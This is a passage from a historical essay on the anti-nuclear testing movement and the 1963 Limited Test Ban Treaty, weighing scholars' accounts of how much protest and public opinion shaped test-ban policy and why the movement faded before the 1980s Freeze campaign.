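The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to want some agreement, as the timing and their letters suggest. But fear of war did not resolve their disagreement over inspections, and it did little to change American opinion of a test ban, which most people had favoured since at least 1955. It also does not explain why Khrushchev rejected a limited ban for months after the crisis and then accepted one in the summer of 1963.

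Public pressure worked more slowly. When Kennedy approved the Pacific tests in April 1962, he wanted them over quickly and with little publicity. According to the record of the meeting, he was the only person there who seemed to think radiation in milk was a real problem. He also expected blame abroad. That spring he considered backing a British proposal for fewer inspections, mainly so that the Russians would be the ones to reject it. Graham regards Kennedy and Macmillan's September 1961 offer of an atmospheric ban as purely for show. Even so, the need to look reasonable, which campaigners in many countries had helped to create, kept Western governments making offers, and by 1963 they had already drafted a suitable treaty.

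Kennedy told a press conference in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he feared a Chinese bomb most of all. His officials hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China to stop developing one, and they discussed joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. Harriman hinted at this in Moscow, but Khrushchev would not take it up and said that having the bomb would make the Chinese "more restrained".

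Khrushchev had his own quarrel with China, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for bitter talks that same July. Harriman concluded that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people refusing to cooperate on "this highly emotional subject". This is the best explanation of why Khrushchev changed his mind when he did, though it rests on Harriman's reading of his motives. Isolating China in this way also depended on the campaigns against fallout, since China's refusal to sign would have embarrassed nobody if people had not cared about the tests. Fear of China was also the most common explanation in the Minnesota Poll, where 28 per cent gave it as Russia's reason for signing and 2 per cent mentioned fallout.

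The treaty failed to stop China from getting the bomb. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American intelligence had warned two years earlier that Moscow was unlikely to have enough influence to prevent it.

The treaty also required little sacrifice from either superpower. They had carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, and they could go on developing weapons underground at greater expense. This explains why the Joint Chiefs and most of the Senate went along, but it cannot be why Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a treaty, because Khrushchev had rejected the same terms in 1959.

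### Could Kennedy have had a comprehensive ban?

In May 1963 a private count of senators showed a comprehensive treaty ten votes short of approval. The same month Senator Thomas Dodd, who had investigated Pauling and SANE, joined Hubert Humphrey in proposing a resolution for a limited ban. Dodd and many other conservatives could support a treaty that did not rely on Soviet promises about underground tests. The Joint Chiefs and Khrushchev also stood in the way of a comprehensive treaty, because the Chiefs opposed any ban on underground tests and Khrushchev ruled out inspectors.

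Graham argues that Kennedy might have got further if he had known what the public thought. On this account, when Kennedy settled on a limited ban in 1962, neither he nor his pollster nor his staff knew that most Americans would support a mutual agreement with inspection. He learned this only from how crowds responded to his speeches in 1963, and he came to regret having given up the larger treaty.

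The evidence for this is thin. Graham relies on two 1989 interviews with Carl Kaysen, who had worked on Kennedy's National Security Council staff, on a 1988 account by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and on a 1973 book by Louis Harris, his pollster. All three knew Kennedy well, but they were looking back after 10 to 26 years, and Kaysen and Wiesner had wanted a wider ban. Gallup had found majorities for a mutual ban in the 1950s, and Harris's poll was in the newspapers a week before the talks began, although Graham says that pollsters began to reveal the depth of support for such a ban only after the negotiators had initialled the treaty.

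Knowing about those majorities would not have changed Khrushchev's position in July. Kennedy had a better opportunity early in the year, when he would have considered five inspections and Khrushchev was still offering two or three. If Kennedy had been sure of public backing, he might have offered five openly, or even accepted three. But no pollster had asked Americans about that choice, and only 47 per cent supported an agreement without conditions. The Senate would also have heard from the Joint Chiefs. Kennedy might have done better if he had known the polls, but he would still have needed ten more senators and a change of position from Moscow.

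### What the treaty changed

The treaty bans tests in the air, in space and under water, as well as any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that sets it off. A country can withdraw on three months' notice.

The three signatories stopped testing in the open air, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. Short-lived iodine-131 then largely disappeared from milk. Strontium-90 took much longer, because debris from the huge tests of 1961 and 1962 was still coming down.

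More than a hundred other countries signed the treaty, but France and China did not, and they went on testing above ground. France exploded 50 bombs over the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and China exploded 23 between 1964 and 1980. Their combined total of 73 was less than a third of what the three original signatories had set off between 1953 and 1958 alone.

Nuclear testing did not slow down after the treaty, and the American stockpile kept growing until 1967. In August 1963, the month Rusk signed the treaty, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests.

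Some of the underground explosions leaked, and both superpowers broke the rule about debris many times, according to Graham. Yet he found that the treaty was the only American-Soviet arms control treaty of the period whose enforcement never became a political controversy in the United States. He thinks it was too popular for conservatives to attack, and the safeguards had already given the armed services most of what they wanted.

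## How much credit do scholars give the movement?

Almost all scholars of the movement think it had some effect on the 1958 test moratorium and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They disagree about how large the effect was, whether it came from protesters or the wider public, and what governments would have done without pressure.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Officials' own statements are difficult to use as evidence of the movement's influence because officials have reasons both to play down public pressure and to exaggerate it. The sociologist David Meyer warns in *How to Save the World* that political leaders rarely credit protesters, especially on national security, and prefer to present policy changes as their own achievements. He therefore gives little weight to memoirs and interviews. Officials can also exaggerate the pressure to win an argument, as Dulles may have done with the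 Defense Department in 1958.

Politicians also praise the public just to flatter it. In August 1959 Eisenhower said in a broadcast from London that people wanted peace so much that governments had better get out of the way. The researchers Richard Taylor and Colin Pritchard, quoted in Peace Magazine's *Over Twenty Years of the CND in Britain*, use the remark to support their view that CND helped bring about the 1963 treaty. Meyer quotes it as an empty compliment from a president who oversaw a huge expansion of the arsenal. Eisenhower left office two and a half years before the treaty was signed, so his remark is poor evidence for or against CND's influence on it.

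Protests and policy changes often have the same cause. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and the public at the same time, and the hydrogen bomb tests alarmed parents in St. Louis as well as governments in Tokyo and Delhi. Meyer finds that campaigns against nuclear weapons usually grow when experts close to government disagree, because the losing side turns to the public for help. American scientists were divided over testing in 1957 and 1958, which gave SANE its expert supporters and gave Eisenhower new advisers who told him a halt was safe. A historian who saw protest grow just before the policy changed could easily credit the protesters with a change that the scientists' disagreement had caused.

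Scholars cannot observe 1958 without the marches, so they have to judge what officials would otherwise have done. Meyer suggests following military doctrine, weapons programmes, spending, treaties and presidential speeches over time, and looking for changes that are hard to explain without the movement. This is sensible, but it depends on how well the analyst knows the other explanations. He also suggests counting protests and organised groups, on the premise that a bigger and longer campaign is more likely to have had influence, which is part of what scholars dispute.

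### What officials said in private

Wittner gives the movement the most credit in *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, a three-volume history published between 1993 and 2003. He worked from government archives, the papers of disarmament groups, memoirs and interviews with former policymakers, and he covered far more countries than anyone else has. He compares the rise and fall of protest with what leaders said in private. He finds that peaks of activism coincided with bursts of arms control, and that leaders made concessions they had not wanted to make.

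Wittner (2004), in *The Power of Protest*, quotes American leaders on the influence of the movement and public opinion. Dulles spoke of a pressure for arms limitation that the United States could not resist without losing its allies' goodwill and the support of "a large part of our own people". Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is!" In November 1961 Kennedy doubted, for domestic political reasons, whether the country could ever test in Nevada again. Jerome Wiesner gave SANE and Women Strike for Peace the major credit for the 1963 test ban treaty, while McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, credited it mainly to world opinion.

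These remarks are good evidence that leaders felt pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure changed the outcome. The United States was already testing underground in Nevada when Kennedy spoke, so he presumably meant open-air tests. Five months later he began a large series of open-air tests over the Pacific, so public opinion seems to have affected the location of the tests more than the decision to hold them.

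The historian David Patterson, who once edited the State Department's published documents, made a broader criticism of Wittner's work in comments at the Wilson Center. He thought the book often let pro-nuclear officials condemn themselves with their most extreme statements, and that most top leaders were fairly pragmatic. Wittner's argument depends on a contrast between what leaders first wanted and what they later did, so judging a leader's starting point by his most bellicose remarks would make later moderation look like a change of mind.

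The movement's influence is hardest to judge in Eisenhower's case. Wittner writes that he took office with no interest in nuclear arms control, whereas Benjamin Greene thinks he wanted a test ban all along. The movement changed the president's mind if Wittner is right, but at most helped him overrule Strauss and Teller if Greene is. Eisenhower considered a moratorium in 1954 and then dropped it, which doesn't fit either account very well.

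Wittner (2009) is less convincing when he writes, in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*, that public sentiment turned sharply against nuclear testing in these years. That is true of Japan, but most American polls found majorities in favor of continuing American tests, except during the moratorium. His case for the movement doesn't need this claim, since Dulles worried more about opinion abroad than at home.

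### Getting tests onto the agenda

Jeffrey Knopf, an American political scientist, reaches a more limited conclusion by looking at each stage of policy separately. He was a student organiser against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s and began his research because he wondered whether it had made any difference. His book *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) examines the protests against testing, missile defence and the arms build-up of the 1980s.

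*Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) sums up the findings, which suggest that protest mainly affected what governments agreed to discuss. Sometimes it forced them to take up arms control in general, and sometimes it made them prioritize one proposal, as it did with testing. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as Atoms for Peace, his plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Knopf thinks that American and foreign protest together made his administration realize it would have to put testing first. Campaigners had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began, but they could later help a sympathetic president get a treaty through the Senate.

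This sequence fits the test ban well. Marchers had no say in whether the Soviet Union should accept three inspections or eight, and Cousins's committee began pressing the Senate once there was a treaty to support. However, Knopf's summary does not separate American protest from foreign protest, and most of Dulles's private remarks in 1958 refer to pressure from abroad.

Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also tested the argument statistically. Using a multivariate analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, he found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War.

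His test comes closest in this literature to a controlled comparison, and it answers the objection that historians quote selectively. But its result is an average for the whole Cold War, so it cannot settle what caused the decisions of 1958 or 1963. This kind of analysis can also account only for causes the researcher has measured, and quarrels among government scientists, which Meyer thinks bring protesters onto the streets, are hard to quantify.

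### How large a majority is enough?

Graham gives more credit to public opinion than to protest. Graham, who had worked for the American government's arms control agency from 1977 to 1981, argued that opinion mattered most in the White House. He was replying to the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had interviewed foreign service officers and mid-level policy experts outside the White House and concluded that the public had little direct influence on foreign policy.

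He studied four arms control efforts: the plan for international control of atomic energy after 1945, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defence (SALT I), and the 1979 treaty on long-range weapons (SALT II), which the Senate never approved. For each he asked whether policy matched public opinion, whether opinion came first, and whether documents showed that officials knew about it. He concluded that the effect of opinion on policy depended on the size of the majority.

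| Public support | Graham's term | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Plurality | Rarely influences decisions |
| 50–59% | Majority | A popular president can defy it, but gives his opponents an opening |
| 60–69% | Consensus | Influences policy even against powerful government agencies |
| 70–79% | Preponderance | Forces the government's hand and deters opponents |
| 80% and over | Virtual unanimity | Sweeps all opposition away |

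He set the level for a consensus near two-thirds because a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate.

Four cases are too few to establish five levels. Graham chose them because they had reached different stages, from a plan that never became an agreement to a treaty in force, which gave him a range of outcomes but left no case on which to test the scale. The polls are also too scattered for such narrow levels. Support for a mutual test ban averaged 73 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 39 per cent of polls would fall below 70, 35 per cent in the seventies and 26 per cent at 80 or more, so a single poll could put the same public in any of three levels.

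The choice of poll question also matters. About 70 per cent of Americans supported arms talks with the Soviet Union throughout the SALT II years, which on Graham's scale should have been enough to get the treaty ratified. Support for the treaty itself never got much above 40 per cent. Graham reasonably uses the lower figure, because government analysts had warned at the time that support for talks and support for the treaty were separate questions. But the scale can predict outcomes only if we know in advance which question will count.

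The test ban does not fit Graham's scale well. About 65 per cent of Americans supported a mutual ban by early 1955, enough on that scale to influence policy over the objections of the Atomic Energy Commission. But Eisenhower took three more years to stop testing, and no comprehensive ban followed. Graham blames the campaigners, arguing that their demand for an immediate halt hid the support for a treaty. He holds their "inept political strategy" indirectly responsible for Kennedy's return to atmospheric tests and for the eventual treaty being only partial.

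That is a serious charge, given that Khrushchev ruled out inspectors in July 1963. Graham supports it with an estimate that a message about stopping tests could appeal to about 15 per cent of the public, and one about a mutual agreement to about 30 per cent. One of the polls behind the higher figure, from April 1957, counted people who favoured a mutual ban and also thought fallout was dangerous. SANE aimed its advertisements about fallout at those people, so the figure doesn't support dropping fallout from the campaign.

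Graham's idea of "two worlds" explains more than his scale does. The first world is the general public, whose views change slowly and mostly in response to events. The second is the politically active, fewer than one person in ten, whose views follow the press and government policy. Officials usually mistake the views of the politically active for those of the general public. During the 1969 dispute over missile defence, more Americans favoured building the system than opposed it, but local protests and heavy television coverage convinced many senators that the public was against it.

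Those senators were responding to a majority that did not exist, so the thresholds cannot explain what they did. If officials mistake the views of active citizens for those of the whole public, a small movement can have more influence than expected from its support in the polls. Graham regards this as a mistake that hurts campaigners later, when an opponent judges public opinion correctly.

### Scientists' contacts with Moscow

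Studies of American opinion explain only the American side of a treaty that also needed Soviet agreement. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how ideas about arms control passed from Western scientists to their Soviet colleagues and then to Soviet leaders from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. The publisher describes the book as a challenge to the view that such contacts had negligible influence and that Ronald Reagan alone deserves the credit for ending the Cold War.

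Evangelista had access to Moscow records that earlier writers could not see, from the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, so he can show which ideas Soviet scientists met abroad and when they brought them home. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review in *Physics Today*, Abrams (2001) praises him for comparing the scientists' part in each decision with rival explanations. The evidence is strongest for the 1972 treaty on missile defence, where Soviet leaders came to accept the American scientists' argument. It is weaker on testing, because Khrushchev did not need foreign scientists to suggest a ban.

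The archives are also biased. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of newer research on Pugwash, Evangelista mentions that Mikhail Millionshchikov wrote his 1972 report on the scientists' talks to justify further government support.

Governments could also influence scientists. The historian Lodovica Clavarino draws this lesson from the Chinese group, which its government controlled. The United States interfered too. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred scientists who advised the US arms control agency from holding separate talks with Soviet colleagues under the Pugwash name. When a government chooses who may attend a meeting, a proposal that comes out of it may be the scientists' own or one that officials wanted to try out. Evangelista says that recent work gives a much richer account of the Soviet side than he could.

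### Was strategic interest enough?

Realists, who explain what states do by power and security, have the simplest account, which is that the treaty suited both superpowers. It restricted them little, since they could still test underground, and it put China in an awkward position. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three government aims in such talks: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Policymakers have usually pursued several of these at once, and officials who want stability or advantage do not need pressure from marchers to negotiate.

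Timing sometimes supports this view. Wittner credits public pressure for Truman's decision to explore the Baruch Plan. But The National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), from an American research group that favours strong nuclear forces, points out that the United States, Britain and Canada had already called for United Nations control of atomic energy in November 1945, before the movement had much influence. This rules out mass protest as the origin of the plan, but not the influence of scientists, since the Franck Report had raised international control with the War Department that June.

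Strategic interest explains the terms of the 1963 treaty better than protest does, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China helps explain its timing. But this realist account doesn't explain why the superpowers were negotiating about tests in the first place. Eisenhower had also proposed Open Skies, Atoms for Peace and a halt to the production of bomb material, any of which might have served stability or strategic advantage just as well as a test ban. Fallout made testing the issue that other governments and their voters cared about.

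Realists can rightly answer that keeping allies is itself a strategic interest, which Dulles was protecting when he argued for a halt to nuclear testing in 1958. But he thought the alliances were in danger because people in Japan, West Germany and Britain objected to the tests. If public opinion abroad counts as part of a state's strategic interest, the realist account and Knopf's differ little.

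### CND by its own standard

Richard Taylor's *Against the Bomb* (1988), the fullest study of the British movement, examines whether CND achieved its aims. According to the book's description, it draws on extensive historical data and the previously unrecorded views of 20 of the movement's leaders. In *CND First Time Around*, a review of the book for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, Anderson (1988) agreed that CND had failed by this standard. Britain kept its bomb, and CND could not even hold the Labour conference to the policy the conference had adopted in 1960.

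Meyer thinks protest movements will nearly always fail such a test, because they ask for much more than they expect to get and their members want different things. But CND's central demand was clear and one government had the power to meet it, so Taylor's standard is fairer to CND than it would be to SANE or Pugwash.

Taylor also concludes that CND was part of the process that broke the post-war consensus in British politics, an effect its founders had not sought. civilresistance.info's *Richard Taylor* describes his perspective as New Left or Marxist, and a writer with that outlook might well value a change in British politics more than a treaty. His claim is plausible, given how many young people first marched at Aldermaston, but it is very hard to test because the Suez crisis, the growth of the universities and the end of deference were changing British politics at the same time.

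### The nuclear taboo

The movement may also have helped to keep nuclear weapons out of later wars. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) describes a nuclear taboo, a widespread revulsion towards nuclear weapons that has made using even small ones practically unthinkable. She traces it to the grassroots movement against the weapons, Cold War power politics and the efforts of states without the bomb to discredit it. In an interview with SGI Quarterly, she says that fear of retaliation explains part of the restraint, but not the cases where the enemy could not retaliate. Like Knopf, she took part in the campaign of the early 1980s, as she notes in the preface to *The Nuclear Taboo*.

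Vietnam is the important case because the United States was losing a long war against an enemy without nuclear weapons. Wittner quotes Bundy's later explanation that "no president could hope for understanding and support from his own countrymen" after using the bomb. Richard Nixon, president from 1969, recalled that the uproar at home and abroad would have damaged his whole foreign policy.

Both men were looking back, and both had reasons to mention the public. Nixon said the uproar would have followed if he had used nuclear weapons or bombed North Vietnam's dikes, so he feared a general outcry against the brutality of the war, not just against the bomb. Fear of retaliation may also have mattered, because North Vietnam was allied with the Soviet Union and China, which both had nuclear weapons (China from 1964).

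The taboo against nuclear war can restrain a president who does not think such a war is wrong but fears an outcry from people who do.

It is less clear how much of the stigma against nuclear weapons the campaigners of 1954 to 1963 created. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, complained in 1956 that the bomb had acquired "a bad name" that inhibited the United States from using it. Graham's polls show that from the mid-1950s, before SANE and CND existed, the American public rejected using nuclear weapons unless the Soviet Union used them first, even as the government was building its strategy around the threat to do so. Graham thinks Americans reached this view on their own, because the United States had not used the bomb in the Korean War and because they knew the Soviet Union could now hit back. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the Japanese petition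 are more likely sources of the bomb's early bad name, which the later groups probably reinforced.

Knopf suggests another way that protest might have made leaders more careful. When a movement forces nuclear weapons onto the agenda, leaders have to learn about them in meetings and briefing papers, and the more they think about the danger, the more cautious they may become. He offers this as speculation, and it would be very difficult to confirm.

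### Why Sweden gave up its bomb

Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons programme and abandoned it in the mid-1960s. It was close to the Soviet Union and outside both alliances, and it began nuclear research soon after Hiroshima. In 1954 the commander of its armed forces publicly recommended getting nuclear weapons. The Social Democratic government kept postponing the decision and eventually let the option lapse. In 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

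The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Tannenwald cites on this question, gives three reasons why states build the bomb: security, domestic politics and norms, such as ideas about what a modern state should have. Sweden's decision involved all three.

Opposition began inside the governing party, whose women's federation came out against a Swedish bomb in 1956. Two years later, writers and other public figures founded the Action Group against a Swedish Atomic Bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander had leaned towards acquiring a bomb, while his foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed it. A firm decision either way might have split the party. In 1959 a party committee proposed postponing the decision and allowing research only into protection against nuclear weapons. The term was loose enough that scientists could continue work that was also useful for a bomb.

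While the politicians waited, the military case weakened. A bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and officers lost their enthusiasm when they saw the cost. The United States discouraged the project and offered nuclear fuel for civilian use on condition that Sweden did not use it for weapons. Swedish planners also came to assume that the United States would intervene if the Soviet Union attacked.

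Cost and strategy best explain why Sweden finally gave up the programme. Party unity explains why it had not committed to a bomb in the late 1950s, when the generals were keenest, and the protesters can claim some credit for that delay. They did not have to win the argument outright, because the bomb looked less useful with each year that passed without a decision.

Britain's movement was far larger than Sweden's, but it failed. CND was working through an opposition party to get the government to give up a weapon it already had. The Swedish protesters had allies in the governing party and were asking it not to build one.

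### Where the accounts agree

Apart from strict realists and scholars who share Cohen's view, these writers accept that public concern helped make nuclear testing the main subject of arms control in the late 1950s. Wittner credits the activists, Knopf credits protest at home and abroad, and Graham mainly credits the public's support for a mutual ban, but they all think that officials left to themselves would have been slower to take up the issue. None of them shows that campaigners decided the technical terms. The unresolved dispute over inspections and the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors did more to shape the treaty than any demonstration did.

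No one claims that the movement stopped the arms race. Rubinson's judgment that dissenting scientists met "consistent defeat" and Taylor's verdict on CND concern disarmament, while the successes Wittner credits to the movement are nearly all cases of restraint. Meyer writes that arms control even helped to protect the arms race from its critics, because a negotiating government could say that it wanted the same things as the protesters. Even Wittner thinks that governments left to themselves drift back towards nuclear weapons, so the gains last only while the public keeps up the pressure.

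## Why did the movement fade, and what did the campaigners of the 1980s change?

In the United States, public concern about nuclear weapons fell away within months of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons, which had risen sharply after the Bravo test, dropped steeply after 1963. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* reports these declines along with a shift in the polls. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but only 16 per cent did in 1965. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war.

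Few Americans had ever put nuclear testing itself at the top of such a list. Campaigners had been drawing on a much wider fear of war, which then faded. SANE was already losing members after its quarrel over communists, and the treaty sped up the loss, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

### Britain and West Germany

The British campaign was in trouble before the treaty. Nehring (2005), in *The British and West German Protests against Nuclear Weapons*, puts the final rally of the Aldermaston march at 20,000 to 25,000 people in 1959, 60,000 to 100,000 in 1960 and 40,000 to 50,000 in 1961, far below the 150,000 that some accounts give for 1961. An activist pamphlet from the early 1980s, *CND 1958-65 Lessons of the First Wave*, describes marches that stayed large for two years after 1961 but lost their urgency. About six months after the Cuban missile crisis, and several months before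 the treaty, Gallup found British worry about nuclear weapons at its lowest since 1957, according to a history on the website Connexions. In spring 1963, Peers (1963), in *The Impasse of CND*, was already writing about the "disintegration" of the Committee of 100.

In West Germany the marches kept growing. Campaigners there had copied the British Easter march in 1960, when about 1,000 people came to the closing rally. A German history, *Die Ostermarsch-Bewegung*, gives 50,000 participants for both 1962 and 1963, 100,000 for 1964 and 150,000 for 1967. In 1963 the marchers wanted nuclear weapons kept off German soil and talks on a nuclear-free zone in central Europe. The test ban treaty met neither their demands nor CND's, so unmet demands alone do not explain why the German marches grew while CND shrank. Party politics may explain the difference. Nehring thinks Harold Wilson drew most of CND's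 supporters back into the Labour Party after the Cuban crisis. The West German Social Democrats had abandoned their own anti-nuclear campaign before the marches began, so the marchers had less reason to return to the party.

### Boyer's explanations and the calendar

Boyer finds two popular explanations too general. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people who cannot bear the thought of annihilation deaden their feelings about it, which he called "psychic numbing". Other writers blamed the Pentagon and its contractors, who had the money to shape opinion. Both explanations apply to 1958 as much as to 1968, so Boyer looks for things that changed, and offers five.

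Americans had some reason to think the danger had passed. The 1963 treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the missile agreements of 1972 looked like progress, and relations with Moscow improved. Boyer concedes that the loss of fear "had a certain rational basis", because people judge the danger by how likely a war seems as well as by how many weapons exist. But the weapons were becoming more dangerous, as American engineers developed missiles that could each carry up to 16 separately aimed warheads. In 1975 the physicist Bernard Feld called the test ban an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Of the five explanations, the belief that the danger had passed fits the dates best. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noticed the change of mood in January 1964 and put it down to the end of the Cuban crisis, the treaty and signs of better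 relations with Moscow. This explanation also fits Britain, where worry fell after the Cuban crisis but before the treaty.

Tests had also moved underground, where nobody could film them or find their fallout in milk. Novelists and film-makers lost interest in the subject, which gave people even less reason to think about it. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that missiles ready to kill "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". The timing of these changes also fits the movement's decline. The dispute over missile defence is further evidence that visibility affected public concern, although Boyer gives it little weight and treats it as mainly a matter for specialists. In June 1967 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, complained that the public seemed hardly to care about missile defence either way, but residents of Boston and Chicago began to protest once the Pentagon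 had chosen sites in their suburbs.

Two of the explanations rely on developments that came too late to account for the collapse of 1963 and 1964. One is that publicity promising cheap electricity and medical wonders from nuclear power distracted people from the bomb. But the nuclear power programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and fear had risen during Eisenhower's earlier campaign for the peaceful atom. The other is that Americans came to trust the experts and their theory of deterrence. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, promoted deterrence in 1967 as the basis of American strategy, under the name "Assured Destruction", and civilian strategists at places like RAND debated it in technical language that few voters could follow. Both developments probably helped keep people calm in the later 1960s, but the Student Peace Union had folded by then.

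Vietnam is the most common explanation for the movement's decline, but it also came too late to explain all of it, because the major American escalation began only in February 1965. The war then came to dominate SANE's work. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and the board agreed that Vietnam must come first until the war ended. Norman Cousins and the executive director, Donald Keys, resigned in 1967 because they thought SANE had moved too close to the radical wing of the antiwar movement. Benjamin Spock, the famous baby doctor and co-chairman who had led it in that direction, soon left as well, and in 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. The war ended in 1975, but the Bulletin's new editor was still lamenting public apathy that December, and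 concern about nuclear weapons did not revive until the end of the decade.

Boyer's most original point is that students had begun to leave before the Vietnam War became activists' main cause. They disliked SANE's reliance on famous sponsors and advertisements, and its purge of communists in 1960 had disgusted many of them. By 1962 thousands preferred to demonstrate. Some went on to Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main organisation of the American New Left. Among them was Todd Gitlin, who had helped lead the student march on Washington in February 1962 and became president of SDS in 1963. When SDS sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods, they found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. SDS's 1963 manifesto cited the test ban as a sign that officials were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war, so radicals could concentrate on other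 things. The purge had kept Cousins welcome at the White House, but it also helped drive away the movement's next generation of organisers.

### Did a partial win disarm the campaign?

*Nuclear Protest Movements* attributes the decline largely to success, because the treaty was signed and many activists felt free to return to their private lives. In Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023), Wittner adds that once people stopped worrying about fallout, they stopped pressing for a ban on underground tests, a ban that might have slowed the arms race. Meyer thinks most protest movements end this way. A campaign grows around a simple demand and shrinks when governments seem able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it.

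In the 1964 British election, the Conservatives used the test ban treaty against CND with a poster that showed a lounging protester holding a CND sign and reminded voters that the Conservatives had signed the treaty. Shaw (2025), in *The campaign and the new movements, 1964–79*, thinks the poster had little effect, and Labour won. Labour's manifesto had dismissed Polaris, the American submarine missile that Britain was buying, in terms CND might have used. As prime minister, Harold Wilson kept Polaris but cut the planned fleet from five submarines to four. Shaw argues that civil servants and military chiefs talked him round because CND had become too weak to stop them.

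The limited ban was probably the most that anyone could have got in the summer of 1963, since Moscow and the Senate both stood in the way of a comprehensive ban. Holding out for more might not have saved the movement either, as the atomic scientists' movement of the 1940s won no treaty and still collapsed. The harm came later, because for some fifteen years no large campaign was asking for a comprehensive ban.

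### The Nuclear Weapons Freeze

Relations between the superpowers broke down again in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union put new SS-20 missiles in Eastern Europe, and NATO decided to station cruise and Pershing missiles in the West. Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, pursued a large arms build-up and appointed officials who talked of prevailing in a nuclear war. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, had proposed that, as a simple first step, the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

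The proposal responded to how governments had beaten earlier campaigns. According to Meyer, officials had found it fairly easy to replace the public's fear of nuclear war with fear of an enemy who had nuclear weapons. Under a freeze, limits on American weapons would take effect only when the same limits applied to Soviet ones. SANE had wanted a mutual ban too, but its advertisements against the next American tests had made this less clear. The freeze would also cover production and deployment, so countries could not keep building warheads by testing them underground, as the 1963 treaty had allowed.

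The organisers also changed their methods. The Freeze campaign started with churches, community groups and local councils instead of eminent sponsors, and then put the question on the ballot. In the autumn of 1982 ten states voted on a Freeze proposal, and nine passed it. David Cortright, who ran SANE at the time, wrote in an essay for the Kroc Institute that more than 18 million people voted on such proposals that year, 60 per cent of them in favour. On 12 June 1982 between 750,000 and a million people had filled the streets around Central Park in New York, in the largest demonstration the country had seen.

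Some people and groups from the earlier wave returned in the 1980s. SANE revived and worked with the new campaign, and Gitlin told his Harvard classmates in 1983 that he had circled back to the politics of 1960 to 1963. There is less evidence that organisers studied the old polls. Thomas Graham's work on the difference between one-sided and mutual proposals appeared only in 1989.

*Engaging the Younger Generations* (Clarke, 2026) reports that polls in 1983 found about 72 per cent of Americans for the Freeze and 20 per cent against. Harris had found almost the same support for a test ban in 1963, counting people who attached conditions. The Freeze campaign had found wording that matched what most Americans had long believed. But wording was not what brought people into the movement, since Britain's CND grew from 4,267 national members in 1979 to 90,000 in 1984 while still asking Britain to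 disarm alone. New missiles and talk of nuclear war frightened people in both countries, and asking both sides to act helped the American campaign mainly at the ballot box.

That advantage made little difference in Congress. The House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution in 1983, but it was nonbinding and so full of qualifications that it had no effect on policy, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The Senate rejected the Freeze. On Graham's scale, support above 70 per cent should compel a government to act, but here it produced a symbolic vote. The Democrats made the Freeze part of their 1984 presidential campaign, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

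### Did the Freeze change Reagan's mind?

Reagan attacked the Freeze and then began to sound more like its supporters. He adopted the line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", opened talks with Moscow and ran for re-election as what Meyer calls, in Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race*, a "born-again arms controller". Cortright points out that this shift came before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. That timing is the best evidence for the campaign's influence, because Gorbachev could not have caused the shift.

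This evidence concerns what Reagan said, however. Meyer notes that while his language softened, military spending rose and NATO's new missiles went into Europe. In March 1983 Reagan also proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down missiles in flight, and Boyer thinks this undercut the Freeze. The proposal offered frightened people another way to escape the nuclear threat, one that required more weapons research.

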